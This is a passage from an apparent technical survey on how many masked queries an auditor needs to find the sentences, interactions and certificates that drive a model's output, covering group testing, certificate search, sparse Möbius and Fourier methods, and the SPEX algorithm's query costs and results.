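Now suppose the model returns only "yes" or "no", and it returns "yes" whenever the mask keeps every sentence of at least one interaction. If all 50 interactions are triples, counting shows that any method needs at least 651 queries. The true minimum can be much higher, because one interaction is enough to produce a "yes", and the auditor then learns nothing about the others. The bounds below leave out interactions that contain a smaller one, like the joint effect in the three-sentence example, because no query can reveal them, as *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) notes.

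Suppose first that the auditor uses a fixed design and wants to know whether sentences 1, 2 and 3 form an interaction. The other 49 interactions are {1, 2, a}, for 49 different sentences a. A useful mask has to keep sentences 1, 2 and 3 and hide all 49 sentences a, since keeping any one of them would produce a "yes" whether or not {1, 2, 3} is an interaction. The auditor doesn't know beforehand which triple to keep and which 49 sentences to hide, so the design needs a suitable mask for every possible combination.

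A collection of masks that keeps any d features while hiding any s others is a *cover-free family*. According to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), the number of masks in such a family must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{s+d}{\log_2\binom{s+d}{d}}\binom{s+d}{d}\log_2 n.$$

The binomial coefficient is at least (s/d)^d, so the size grows exponentially with d when s is much larger than d. The formula holds for large n, but in the running example we can count directly. The most useful masks keep five sentences, and each works for only about one in 66,744 combinations of a triple and 49 others. A fixed design that always succeeds therefore needs at least 66,745 masks, while trying every triple takes 161,700.

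An adaptive design needs fewer queries, but the number still grows exponentially. *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) proves a lower bound on the order of (2s/d)^(d/2) for interactions of mixed sizes. So many queries are needed because small interactions can hide large ones. For example, suppose there are eight groups of four sentences, and every pair within a group is an interaction, for a total of 48 pairs. One further interaction contains one sentence from each group. Any mask that keeps two sentences from the same group returns "yes" because of that pair, so only masks that keep at most one sentence per group can be informative. Each of these tests at most one of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations, so the auditor may need 65,535 queries to find the right one, even knowing all the pairs.

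The same document is easy to audit when the answers are numerical. Suppose every coefficient is 1. Hiding a sentence removes its three pairs and lowers the output by 3, or by 4 if the sentence also belongs to the large interaction. The auditor can find all eight members of that interaction with 33 queries, one on the complete document and one with each of the 32 sentences hidden in turn.

The table compares the lower bounds for 100 sentences and up to 50 interactions. The bound from hidden interactions is the exact version that Abasi and colleagues state. An adaptive method with yes-or-no answers must satisfy both this bound and the counting bound, so the larger number applies.

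| Answers and argument | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| numerical, formula of Erginbas and colleagues | 62 | 136 |
| yes-or-no, counting | 651 | 1,985 |
| yes-or-no, interactions hidden behind pairs | 215 | 65,535 |
| yes-or-no, fixed masks | 66,745 | about 296 billion |

An adaptive auditor who gets yes-or-no answers might find interactions among up to three sentences with hundreds or thousands of queries. For interactions among up to ten, the worst case requires more queries than most budgets allow, so access to log-probabilities helps much more when d, the maximum interaction size, is large.

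These are worst cases, and some kinds of structure avoid them. The large interaction in the example is hard to find because it is so much bigger than the pairs. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) shows that if all interactions have the same size d, the number of queries needs to grow only in proportion to s, apart from a factor that depends on log n and a still large factor of about 2^(4d). *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) shows that if interactions share no features, an adaptive method can find them all with about n queries times a power of log n, however large they are. But no method can do this with a polynomial number of queries in a fixed number of rounds. The result also doesn't apply to the running example, because 50 triples cannot fit into 100 sentences without overlapping.

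Interactions are also easier to find when they are placed at random. In the worst case, even for pairs, a fixed design needs at least on the order of s² log n or n² queries, whichever is smaller. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) shows that fewer are enough when the interactions are random. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) studies the same question for triples. These results may not help much with real documents, where interactions probably cluster around a few important sentences.

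### Finding a set of features that fixes the output

Sometimes the auditor needs only a set of sentences that is enough to explain the decision, not every interaction. A *certificate* is a set of features that fixes the output. If five sentences of a loan file are a certificate for "reject", the model rejects the file no matter which other sentences are masked. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how many yes-or-no queries it takes to find a certificate, assuming that every masked version of the input has one of at most k features.

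The minimum number of queries depends on whether the function is *monotone*, which means that keeping more sentences can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. For monotone functions, the minimum is on the order of k log n. Suppose the model returns "yes" only when k particular sentences are all present. A certificate for the complete document must then contain all k of them, and any of the C(n, k) sets could be the right one. For five sentences out of 100, this again gives 27 queries. An auditor who accepts any ten sentences that include the five needs at least 19, because a list of ten contains 252 sets of five. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) gives an algorithm that matches the k log n bound up to a constant factor.

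For arbitrary functions, the minimum rises to the order of 2^k + k log n queries, because these functions can contain a hard-to-find pattern that monotone functions cannot. Suppose the model rejects a version of a file only if k particular sentences match a pattern, with some present and the others missing. The auditor knows neither the sentences nor the pattern. Any mask the auditor picks has only a 1 in 2^k chance of matching, and until one does, every answer is "approve" and gives almost no information about which sentences matter. With k = 10, the chance of seeing any rejection in 100 queries is below 10 percent. Yet the complete file may have a certificate of just one sentence, because keeping any sentence that the pattern requires to be missing guarantees approval.

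For monotone functions, the number of queries is again exponential in k if the auditor cannot choose the masks. A random mask that keeps each sentence with probability 1/2 keeps all of k particular sentences with probability 1/2^k. Blanc and colleagues prove that any method limited to such masks needs on the order of 2^k of them.

Finding the shortest certificate can take far more queries than finding a short one. Gupta and Manoj describe a monotone function that returns "yes" for every mask that keeps more than k features and "no" for every mask that keeps fewer. Among masks that keep exactly k, it returns "yes" for only one. For a document with n = 100 sentences and k = 5, any six sentences are a certificate for the complete document, but an auditor needs at least 37,643,760 queries to have an even chance of finding the only certificate of five. This doesn't contradict the k log n bound,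 because some masked versions of this document have only very large certificates. In practice, an auditor should look for a certificate from which no sentence can be dropped, even if it isn't the shortest.

### Comparing a budget with the floor

A lower bound can show that a query budget is too small, but not that it is large enough. If a firm reports exactly which five of 100 sentences matter after 20 yes-or-no queries, it either knew something about the document beforehand or had at most a 1.4 percent chance of being right. A budget of 200 numerical queries is above every lower bound for numerical answers in the running example, but none of these results provides a method that works with 200.

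Prior knowledge lowers the floor because it reduces the number of possible explanations. If the auditor knows that sentences interact only within a window of five consecutive sentences, the number of candidate sets falls from 166,751 to 1,071, and the floor falls from 116 queries to 51. If the auditor is wrong about this, they will miss the interactions between distant sentences. Both floors apply to recovering every interaction exactly. An auditor who only wants an R² of 0.9 may need fewer queries, since they can leave out many weak interactions.

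Document length has little effect on the lower bound. Increasing the length from 100 to 1,000 sentences raises the bound from 62 to 103 queries under the formula of Erginbas and colleagues, although the number of candidate sets grows a thousandfold. The number of interactions matters more. With 200 interactions among 100 sentences, the bound is 187 queries. An auditor who stopped after 150 queries because a pilot had estimated only 50 interactions could not have been certain of recovering all 200.

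## Finding relevant features from yes-or-no answers

The counting bound shows that an auditor who sees only whether the output changed needs at least 27 queries to find five relevant sentences among 100. Group testing methods come close to this bound. Robert Dorfman proposed the first one in 1943 for the army's syphilis screening. The army would divide recruits into pools, test each pool once, and then test everyone in a positive pool individually. For k cases among n people, Aldridge and colleagues give the best pool size as √(n/k), which keeps the total to about 2√(nk) tests. With five cases among 100 people, 20 pools of five need at most 45 tests.

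An auditor pools sentences by hiding them together. If the output doesn't change, the auditor concludes that none of them is relevant. This assumes that hiding any relevant sentence, alone or with others, changes the output. The assumption fits a question whose answer combines five facts, each stated once, but documents that repeat a fact require other methods.

Group testing identifies individual features, which can reduce the number of queries needed to find their interactions. Once the auditor knows which five sentences matter, 32 masks cover every combination of them, and numerical answers for those masks are enough to calculate every interaction among the five. In the running example, about 78 of the 100 sentences matter, which is too many for this approach, so the examples below assume five relevant sentences.

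### Binary splitting

An adaptive auditor can find a relevant sentence by hiding half of the document, checking whether the output changes, and repeating this in the half that must contain a relevant sentence. In a document of n sentences, each search takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ queries, so finding five sentences among 100 takes about 35. When several sentences are relevant, the auditor learns little from the early queries of each search, because half the document almost certainly contains at least one relevant sentence. Hwang's *generalized binary splitting* starts with smaller groups. As Baldassini and colleagues describe it, the group size is a power of two, chosen so that the output is about as likely to change as not.

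Suppose a document has 16 sentences and only sentences 8 and 11 matter. The auditor knows that exactly two matter, but not which ones. A group of four sentences has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one that matters, so the search starts with a group of four.

| Query | Sentences hidden | Output | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | same | 1–4 are irrelevant |
| 2 | 5–8 | changes | a relevant sentence is among 5–8 |
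| 3 | 5–6 | same | it is 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 7 | same | it is 8, and the other one is among 9–16 |
| 5 | 9–12 | changes | the other one is among 9–12 |
| 6 | 9–10 | same | it is 11 or 12 |
| 7 | 11 | changes | it is 11 |

There are 120 possible pairs, so no method can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than seven queries. An auditor who wasn't sure that only two sentences mattered could add an eighth query that hides every sentence except 8 and 11, and continue the search if the output changed.

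Hwang's method needs at most log₂ C(n, k) + k queries, which is no more than k log₂(n/k) + 2.5k. The first bound gives 31 queries for five sentences among 100 and 47 for five among 1,000, so a document ten times as long needs only 16 more. Run one after another at two seconds each, 31 queries take about a minute. An auditor can search many documents at the same time.

### Masks fixed in advance

The simplest fixed design hides each sentence with probability p in each query. After collecting the answers, the auditor rules out every sentence that was hidden in any query that left the output unchanged, and reports the rest as relevant. Aldridge and colleagues call this rule COMP.

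A yes-or-no answer carries the most information when both outcomes are equally likely. The output stays the same if the mask keeps all k relevant sentences, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this to one half gives

$$p = 1-2^{-1/k}\approx\frac{\ln 2}{k},$$

or about 14 of 100 sentences when k = 5. Hiding half of the document, as the pilot did, is a poor choice here. The output would stay the same in only one query out of 32, and each answer would carry about 0.2 bits, so even a perfect decoder would need about 130 queries. With 20 relevant sentences, only one query in a million would leave the output unchanged. A small hidden share has another advantage for language models: the model still reads most of the document, which limits missingness bias.

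COMP uses only the queries that leave the output unchanged. One query rules out a given irrelevant sentence with probability p(1 − p)^k, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), slightly above ln 2/k. For five relevant sentences among 100, 109 random masks with p = 1/6 are enough for a 95 percent chance of a fully correct list, while p = 1/2 requires about 480. Hiding each sentence separately takes only 100 queries and always gives the correct list, so random masks with COMP are not worth using on a document of this length. They are worthwhile for longer inputs, since 143 masks are enough for 1,000 sentences.

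The auditor needs fewer queries if they hide every sentence in the same number of randomly chosen queries. Independent random choices leave some sentences hidden in very few queries, and those are the ones the auditor fails to clear. With the more even design, 80 queries are enough for 100 sentences if the auditor hides each sentence in 11 of them. Aldridge and colleagues report that, for large n, this design reduces the number of queries by about 23 percent.

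The auditor can also use the queries that changed the output. If COMP has ruled out all but one of the sentences hidden in such a query, the remaining one must be relevant. A decoder called DD reports only the sentences it can prove relevant in this way. It may miss relevant sentences but never reports an irrelevant one, so an auditor who plans to accuse a lender of using a particular sentence should use DD. An auditor who wants to be sure of catching every sentence that influenced a credit decision should use COMP, whose only mistakes are to include irrelevant sentences.

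Fixed designs need an estimate of k to set the hidden share, but a rough estimate is enough. For COMP on a large input, assuming half the true k requires about 36 percent more queries, and assuming twice the true k requires about 21 percent more, so overestimating is safer.

Some auditors may need a fixed design that always works. COMP never fails if the masks form a *disjunct matrix*: for any k sentences and any other sentence, some mask hides that other sentence and keeps all k. Whichever k sentences are relevant, every other sentence then has a query that clears it. This is the cover-free family of the previous section, for interactions of size one. Aldridge and colleagues give a random construction that proves such a matrix exists with about

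$$e\,(k+1)\,\ln\!\left((k+1)\binom{n}{k+1}\right)\ \approx\ e\,(k+1)^2\ln n$$

masks, which is on the order of k² log n. For five relevant sentences this is about 600 masks when n = 1,000. When n = 100 it is 370, which is worse than hiding each sentence separately. Better constructions might exist for 100 sentences, but a lower bound in the same survey rules out any saving once ten of them may be relevant.

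### How much adaptivity saves

The table compares the number of queries these designs need when five of 100 sentences are relevant, not counting the query on the complete document. In the fifth row, the auditor sends 22 masks, with each sentence hidden in three of them, and then hides each sentence that the first round did not clear.

| Design | Queries | Rounds | Correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
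| independent random masks | 109 | 1 | 95 percent |
| each sentence separately | 100 | 1 | always |
| every sentence hidden in 11 masks | 80 | 1 | 95 percent |
| Dorfman's pools of five | at most 45 | 2 | always |
| 22 masks, then single sentences | about 39 on average | 2 | always |
| generalized binary splitting | at most 31 | up to 31 | always |

Most of the benefit comes from adding a second round. An auditor who sees one set of answers before choosing the next masks needs about half as many queries as the best single-round design in the table, and eliminates the chance of error.

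For very large inputs, the advantage of adaptivity depends on how k grows with n. Write k = n^α, so that α = 0.5 means 100 relevant sentences among 10,000. Adaptive methods come arbitrarily close to the counting bound, k log₂(n/k), for every α below 1. The best fixed design with a small chance of error needs about

$$\max\left\{k\log_2\frac{n}{k},\ \frac{k\ln k}{(\ln 2)^2}\right\}$$

queries. The second term is there because a fixed design can overlook a relevant sentence if every mask that hides it also hides another relevant one. The answers would then be the same if the sentence were irrelevant. This term becomes the larger of the two when α exceeds ln 2/(1 + ln 2), or about 0.409. Below that threshold a fixed design can match an adaptive one. Above it, the fixed design needs 1.4 times as many queries at α = 0.5, 3.4 times as many at 0.7 and 13 times as many at 0.9.

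Two rounds are enough to remove this gap. *Optimal Adaptive Group Testing* (Hahn-Klimroth and Loick, 2019) gives an efficient method that approaches the counting bound for every α between 0 and 1. The first round uses nearly all the queries and produces a list with a small proportion of errors. In the second round, the auditor hides each listed sentence separately to remove false entries, and runs a small COMP design on the other sentences to find the few that the first round missed. This method still has a small chance of error. According to Aldridge and colleagues, an error-free method with two rounds needs on average at least 1.44 times as many queries as the counting bound, while one with four rounds can approach the bound.

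Aldridge (2012) wrote in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* that "adaptive testing does not help much", which seems to contradict these results. Aldridge correctly argued that adaptive and fixed designs obey the same lower bound when a small chance of error is acceptable, but this doesn't show that fixed designs can reach the bound. Aldridge left open whether there was a gap, and later work found one above α = 0.409. Aldridge also noted that the gap is large for guaranteed recovery. The early claim therefore holds for long inputs with few relevant features and some tolerance for error. It is a poor guide for 100 sentences, where terms that vanish for huge n still account for much of the number of queries.

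Adaptive searches are also safer to interrupt, because an auditor who stops binary splitting early has a correct partial list. Aldridge and colleagues describe an "all-or-nothing" threshold for random masks that change the output half the time. In a very large input, the auditor can identify almost all the relevant features with slightly more queries than the counting bound, but almost none with slightly fewer.

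### Wrong answers

If a model's output varies from one run to the next, some answers will be wrong. With a 5 percent error rate, the chance that all 31 answers in a binary search are correct is only 20 percent, and a single wrong answer can rule out a relevant sentence or send the search into the wrong half. Sending each query five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 96 percent but takes 155 queries. This works only if the errors are independent, so it fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same masked input.

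Repeating queries is a crude way to handle wrong answers, because errors raise the information-theoretic minimum only by a factor of 1/(1 − h(ρ)), where ρ is the error rate and h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). At 5 percent, the factor is 1.4, which raises the minimum from 27 queries to about 37. In a fixed design, the auditor can adapt COMP by clearing a sentence only if enough of the queries that hid it left the output unchanged. Aldridge and colleagues simulated several decoders with 500 items, ten of them relevant, and a 5 percent error rate. Belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the probability that each item is relevant, needed the fewest tests, and the adapted COMP rule needed the most.

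### Two documents that each suffice

Suppose a prompt contains 16 documents, and documents 5 and 12 both state the fact that the model needs. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the answer. An auditor who hides the documents in groups of four gets the original answer from all four queries and concludes that none of the 16 matters. But when all 16 are hidden, the model no longer gives that answer. Any group test should therefore end with a query that hides everything the auditor has cleared. If the output changes, the cleared documents probably contain redundant evidence.

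A simple fix is for the auditor to hide the documents one at a time, leaving each one hidden unless the answer changes. Document 5 stays hidden because document 12 still supplies the fact. Hiding document 12 then removes the answer, so the auditor restores that document. At the end only document 12 is left, and it is a certificate for the answer. Blanc and colleagues credit this method to Dana Angluin. It works for any monotone function and takes n queries.

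Angluin's method is a *local search*, meaning that it starts from the complete input and each new mask differs in one feature from an earlier one. Blanc and colleagues prove that every local search needs a number of queries proportional to n, even when a single feature decides the output. For example, if only one of 100 sentences matters and the auditor has changed 50 of them one at a time, there is an even chance that the relevant sentence is not among those 50, in which case every answer so far has been the same. An auditor who hides 50 sentences at once learns from a single query which half contains the relevant sentence.

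Blanc and colleagues instead propose a method that needs on the order of k⁸ log n queries, where k is the size of the largest certificate that any masked version of the input requires. It first estimates the share of features that a random mask must keep for the answer to appear half the time. It then finds the feature with the most influence on the output at that share, fixes it as kept or hidden, and repeats until the output is constant. Each step changes the share by at least on the order of 1/k³, so about k³ steps are enough. This produces a certificate for some version of the input. The auditor repeats the procedure to get one for the actual input, then trims it with Angluin's method. The result was a theoretical advance, but for k = 5 and n = 100 the expression k⁸ log₂ n is about 2.6 million, far more than Angluin's 100 queries.

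Gupta and Manoj replaced this with a much simpler binary search. In the example with 16 documents, the auditor first hides everything and confirms that the answer disappears. The auditor then finds the smallest number s such that documents 1 to s are enough for the answer. Keeping 1–8 works, 1–4 fails, 1–6 works and 1–5 works, so s = 5 and document 5 must be part of the certificate. Finally, the auditor keeps only document 5. The answer appears, so document 5 is a certificate, found with six queries. If document 5 had not been enough, the auditor would have kept it in every later query and searched documents 1–4 for the next member in the same way.

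Finding each member of the certificate takes at most about log₂ n + 1 queries. For a certificate of k = 5 sentences out of n = 100, the whole search takes at most about 40 queries. Every sentence in the result is necessary. The method also works on a numerical output that never falls as the mask keeps more features. The auditor runs it once to show that the output can't be lower than the original and once to show that it can't be higher. Combining the two certificates gives at most 2k features.

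A certificate shows that document 5 is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. To find the other copy, the auditor keeps document 5 hidden and runs the search again, which leads to document 12. With both hidden, the answer disappears, so the auditor can report that the model needed either document 5 or document 12. This procedure misses certificates that overlap with earlier ones. If documents 1 and 2 are together sufficient, and so are 1 and 3, the auditor misses the second pair because document 1 is already hidden. These searches also keep very little of the input, so missingness bias is a greater concern than in Hwang's method, which uses small groups.

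### When hiding more restores the answer

All of these methods fail if the output isn't monotone. In the film review with rounded numbers, the complete text scores +1, hiding either "never" or "fails" gives −1, and hiding both gives 0. If the auditor sees only whether the score is negative, hiding one of the two words changes the answer but hiding both doesn't, so any group that contains both words appears irrelevant. Gupta and Manoj's search fails at its first step because hiding every word gives a score of 0, and therefore the same answer as the complete review. The search returns an empty certificate, which would mean that no word matters.

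The auditor can sometimes tell from answers already collected that the function isn't monotone. This happens when hiding one group changes the output but hiding a larger group that contains it does not. Failing to find such a pair doesn't show that the function is monotone, because a non-monotone function may not produce one among the masks the auditor sends. The lower bound of 2^k for arbitrary functions implies that no method can always find a certificate for such functions with few queries.

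A practical alternative is to accept an *approximate certificate*, a set of features that fixes the output for all but a small share of masks. Blanc and colleagues trace the idea to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who called such sets anchors. The auditor can test a candidate set by keeping its features, hiding the others at random, and counting how often the output changes. If the output stays the same in 59 independent random masks, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it changes in fewer than 5 percent of all such masks. The empty certificate in the film review would fail this test quickly, because a random mask keeps exactly one of "never" and "fails" half the time.

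## Structured masks fixed in advance

The running example has too many relevant sentences for group testing to be a useful first step towards finding the interactions, but numerical answers let the auditor look for them directly. The auditor plans the masks so that the answers combine into a limited number of sums, each containing some of the coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient, and extra queries, also planned in advance, reveal which set of sentences it belongs to.

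### Four sums from four queries

Suppose the auditor picks two groups of sentences, A and B, and sends four versions of the document: the full text, the text without A, the text without B, and the text without either. An AND term counts only if the mask keeps all its sentences, so hiding A removes every interaction that includes a sentence in A. Subtracting the model's answers from one another then gives four sums of Möbius coefficients.

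| Interactions in the sum | Calculation |
|---|---|
| those with no sentence in A or B | f(without A and B) |
| those with a sentence in A but none in B | f(without B) − f(without A and B) |
| those with a sentence in B but none in A | f(without A) − f(without A and B) |
| those with sentences in both | f(complete) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B) |

Each of the 2^n coefficients falls into exactly one sum. With b groups instead of two, 2^b queries give 2^b sums. Engineers call this mixing of coefficients *aliasing* and usually try to prevent it. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) arranges it deliberately, so that the sums work like the check equations of an error-correcting code.

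In one example, a document has six sentences and three interactions that the auditor doesn't know. Sentence 3 alone has weight −3, the pair {1, 4} has weight 4, and the pair {2, 5} has weight 6. The auditor tries two groupings.

| Sum | A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 6} | A = {1, 3}, B = {2, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| B only | −3 | 6 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The auditor sees the sums but not which interactions they contain. To identify them, the auditor repeats the queries once for each sentence, with that sentence also hidden. In the first grouping, the sum of −3 becomes 0 when sentence 3 is hidden and otherwise stays the same, so it contains one interaction, {3}, with weight −3. The sum of 10 drops to 6 when sentence 1 is hidden. If it contained only one interaction, it would either stay at 10 or become 0, so it must contain at least two.

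In the second grouping, the sum of 6 drops to zero when either sentence 2 or sentence 5 is removed, which identifies the interaction {2, 5}. This pair is also part of the sum of 10 in the first grouping, and subtracting its 6 leaves 4. Once the pair's contribution is subtracted from the repeated queries too, the remainder drops to zero when either sentence 1 or sentence 4 is removed, so the last interaction is {1, 4}. Subtracting known coefficients to isolate others is called *peeling*, and it needs no new queries. The eight masks, each in seven versions, make 56 queries, but many are duplicates, so they use only 26 of the 64 possible masks.

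Peeling stops early if every remaining sum contains two or more unknown coefficients, as *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) explains. More groupings or more sums make this less likely. Li and colleagues proved that three groupings are enough for a large number of randomly placed coefficients, if each grouping has at least 0.4073 sums per coefficient and the auditor can always recognize a sum that contains only one coefficient. For 50 interactions, each grouping needs 21 sums, rounded up to 32 because the number must be a power of two. Even with 32 sums, there is about a 4 percent chance that some pair of interactions shares a sum in all three groupings.

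### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues turned this procedure into the Sparse Möbius Transform in *Learning to Understand*. They write K for the sparsity and t for the degree, which are s and d here. The general version needs on the order of Kn queries. It uses three groupings, each with a number of sums proportional to K, and hides each of the n features in turn to identify what a sum contains. In a simulation with 100 coefficients and 1,000 features, it recovered the function exactly from about 100,000 queries, which equals Kn.

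The proof for this version assumes that every set of features is equally likely to be an interaction. In a document of 100 sentences, a set drawn this way would contain about 50 sentences on average. The masks suit that assumption because each grouping varies only b sentences and keeps all the others. They work badly for triples because, if b = 5, about 86 percent of all triples contain none of the five varied sentences, so their coefficients are added into the same sum.

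The low-degree version instead hides groups of sentences taken from a group-testing matrix. For triples, each group should contain about 20 of the 100 sentences, so that a random triple has about an even chance of including at least one sentence from the group. Five such groups spread the triples fairly evenly over 32 sums.

Group testing also reduces the number of masks needed for the identification step. For six features and interactions of one feature each, Kang and colleagues hide {1, 2, 3, 4}, then {1, 2, 5, 6}, then {1, 3, 5}. A coefficient for feature 4 vanishes only under the first mask, and every other feature also has a unique pattern, so three extra masks are enough instead of six. For interactions of up to t features, the number of extra masks grows as t log n, so the total is on the order of Kt log n queries. The proof covers t up to about n^0.409, and fixed group testing matches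 adaptive group testing below the same exponent.

In the running example, Kt log₂ n is about 1,000, but the formula leaves out constant factors. Three groupings of 32 sums, with each sentence hidden in turn, take 3 × 32 × 101 = 9,696 queries. Group testing may not reduce this number much for 100 sentences. With the COMP rule from the previous section, the auditor would need 68 hidden groups for a 95 percent chance of identifying one triple correctly, and there are 50 interactions to identify. Kang and colleagues used 1,000 hidden groups for 500 features in a simulation with noise.

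A more serious problem is that the low-degree proof still assumes random placement, now among all sets of up to t features. About 97 percent of those sets in the running example are triples, so under this assumption few effects involve single sentences or pairs. Real interactions also tend to occur together with their subsets, as Butler and colleagues found, and nested sets are hard to separate with this design. A group distinguishes the pair {1, 2} from the triple {1, 2, 3} only if it contains sentence 3 but neither sentence 1 nor sentence 2. With five groups of 20 sentences each, the two sets share a sum about half the time, and they share one in all three groupings about 13 percent of the time. Two unrelated triples share a sum in all three groupings about 1 time in 30,000.

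Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions may be correlated. They argue that correlation should make the task easier in principle, since finding one interaction gives clues about others, but their algorithm doesn't use those clues. Erginbas and colleagues call the assumption "very restrictive", and their adaptive algorithms don't require it.

### Why SPEX uses parity terms

SPEX keeps the aliasing and peeling but looks for Fourier coefficients, because they are less sensitive to errors than Möbius coefficients. For Kang and colleagues, these errors include both random variation in the model's answers and the effect of a real model's huge number of tiny coefficients, which disturb every sum.

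The auditor also identifies sets differently, by *flipping* a sentence in every mask (hiding it where it was kept and keeping it where it was hidden) instead of hiding one more sentence. A parity term changes sign only if its set contains the flipped sentence. A sum with one coefficient therefore keeps its size under every flip, and the flips that change its sign identify the sentences in the set. In an example from Li and colleagues, a sum contains a coefficient of 4 for {2, 3} and a coefficient of 1 for {1, 3}. Flipping feature 1 changes the total from 5 to 4 − 1 = 3, so the sum must contain more than one coefficient.

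The disadvantage is that there are more coefficients to find. By Li and colleagues' threshold, the 351 parity terms of the running example need at least 143 sums per grouping, which rounds up to the next power of two, 256, compared with 32 for the 50 AND terms.

### How SPEX chooses its masks and decodes the answers

For each of three groupings, SPEX draws b random lists of sentences, which form the rows of a random matrix. Each list includes each sentence with probability one half. Each of the 2^b subsets of these lists defines a mask that keeps the sentences appearing on an odd number of the lists in the subset. With b = 8, each grouping has 256 masks, nearly all of which keep about half the document.

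The lists also determine which sum a coefficient falls into. Each set T gets a label h(T) of b bits, which record whether T contains an odd or even number of sentences from each list. Applying the Fourier formula to the 2^b answers gives one sum for each label j:

$$U_p(j)=\sum_{T:\,h(T)=j}\sigma(p,T)\,F(T).$$

Here p is the set of flipped sentences, and σ(p, T) is −1 if T contains an odd number of them and +1 otherwise. For 100 sentences and b = 8, each sum covers 2^92 possible sets, almost all with negligible coefficients. Unlike the groups in the Möbius version, random lists separate nested sets well. The label of {1, 2, 3} differs from that of {1, 2} whenever sentence 3 is on at least one list, so the two sets share a sum with probability 1/256.

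Flipping each of 100 sentences separately would take 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568 queries. SPEX instead flips groups of sentences taken from a *BCH code*. Such a code adds check bits to a digital message so that the receiver can locate and correct up to t wrong bits. In SPEX, t limits the size of the interactions it can find, and Kang and colleagues set t = 5.

T can be written as a 100-bit message with a 1 for each sentence in T, and the code adds check bits to this message. The auditor can't see the message, but each flipped group reveals one check bit, because the coefficient changes sign exactly when that bit is 1. SPEX fills in zeros for the 100 unknown bits and passes the result to a decoder. The zeros are wrong only at the sentences in T, so the decoder finds T by correcting those bits.

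The decoder uses the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which constructs a polynomial whose roots give the positions of the errors. This lets it identify T without testing the 79 million sets of up to five sentences. Decoding succeeds if the number of sentences in T plus the number of wrong check bits is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a set of three sentences even if two signs are wrong, but it can identify a set of five only if every sign is right. To tolerate more errors, SPEX also uses Chase decoding, which tries alternative values for the least reliable signs.

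SPEX then checks that the decoded set has the same label as the sum it came from, and that the flipped sums closely match the expected signs. A random wrong set would pass the label check one time in 256. If the set passes both checks, SPEX estimates its coefficient by correcting the signs of the flipped sums and averaging them. It then subtracts the estimate from the matching sum in every grouping and tries again to decode the sums that changed. Some errors may remain, because if a wrong set passes both checks, subtracting its estimate distorts those sums.

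### The number of queries

With C groupings, SPEX needs about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n$$

queries. For C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 100, this is about 25,500. The actual number is 31,488, because BCH codes come in fixed sizes. The code for 93 to 215 features has 40 check bits, and the unflipped masks bring the number of versions to 41. An input of 92 sentences would need only 27,648 queries, while one of 1,000 sentences would need 43,008.

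The number of queries depends much more on b than on the length of the document. The table lists the number of queries for 93 to 215 features, along with the number of randomly placed coefficients that Li and colleagues' threshold allows.

| b | Sums in three groupings | Coefficients at the threshold | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 39 | 1,968 |
| 6 | 192 | 157 | 7,872 |
| 8 | 768 | 628 | 31,488 |

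At two seconds per query, 31,488 queries would take about 17 and a half hours one after another, or about a minute if the interface accepts 1,000 at a time. That is less than a fifth of the 166,751 queries needed to test every set of up to three sentences, and about 1/2,500 of the number needed for sets of up to five. It is about 190 times the lower bound of 169 queries for fixed designs, which assumes exact answers. Butler and colleagues describe the number of queries SPEX needs as potentially prohibitive for large models, and their tree-based successor needs about a tenth as many.

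### What SPEX lacks in theory

No theorem gives the number of queries SPEX needs to find the important interactions, or the probability that it finds them. Kang and colleagues leave this analysis to future work. They prove only that the decoder finds the right set when few enough signs are wrong, and they can't say in advance how often that will happen for a given model.

Results for earlier algorithms don't fill the gap. Li and colleagues proved that noise raises the number of queries only by a constant factor, but they assumed exact sparsity and randomly placed coefficients of equal size. Kang and colleagues followed this work in using three groupings, but report that the original algorithm failed on every problem they tried. In language models, the coefficients vary in size and the important sets overlap. Overlap also makes collisions in SPEX dependent on each other. For example, if {1}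 and {2} share a sum, then so do {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The evidence for SPEX comes from experiments, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse. An auditor therefore can't conclude from 31,488 completed queries that it has found every interaction above a certain size.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, the small classifier DistilBERT rated 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words as positive or negative. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP.

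The comparison includes three methods that give each feature one score (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and three that also score interactions (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor). All methods used the same number of masks, set by b = 8. The table shows the average R² on new random masks. Dashes mark inputs too long for the interaction methods, which have to list every combination of features up to a chosen size.

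| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
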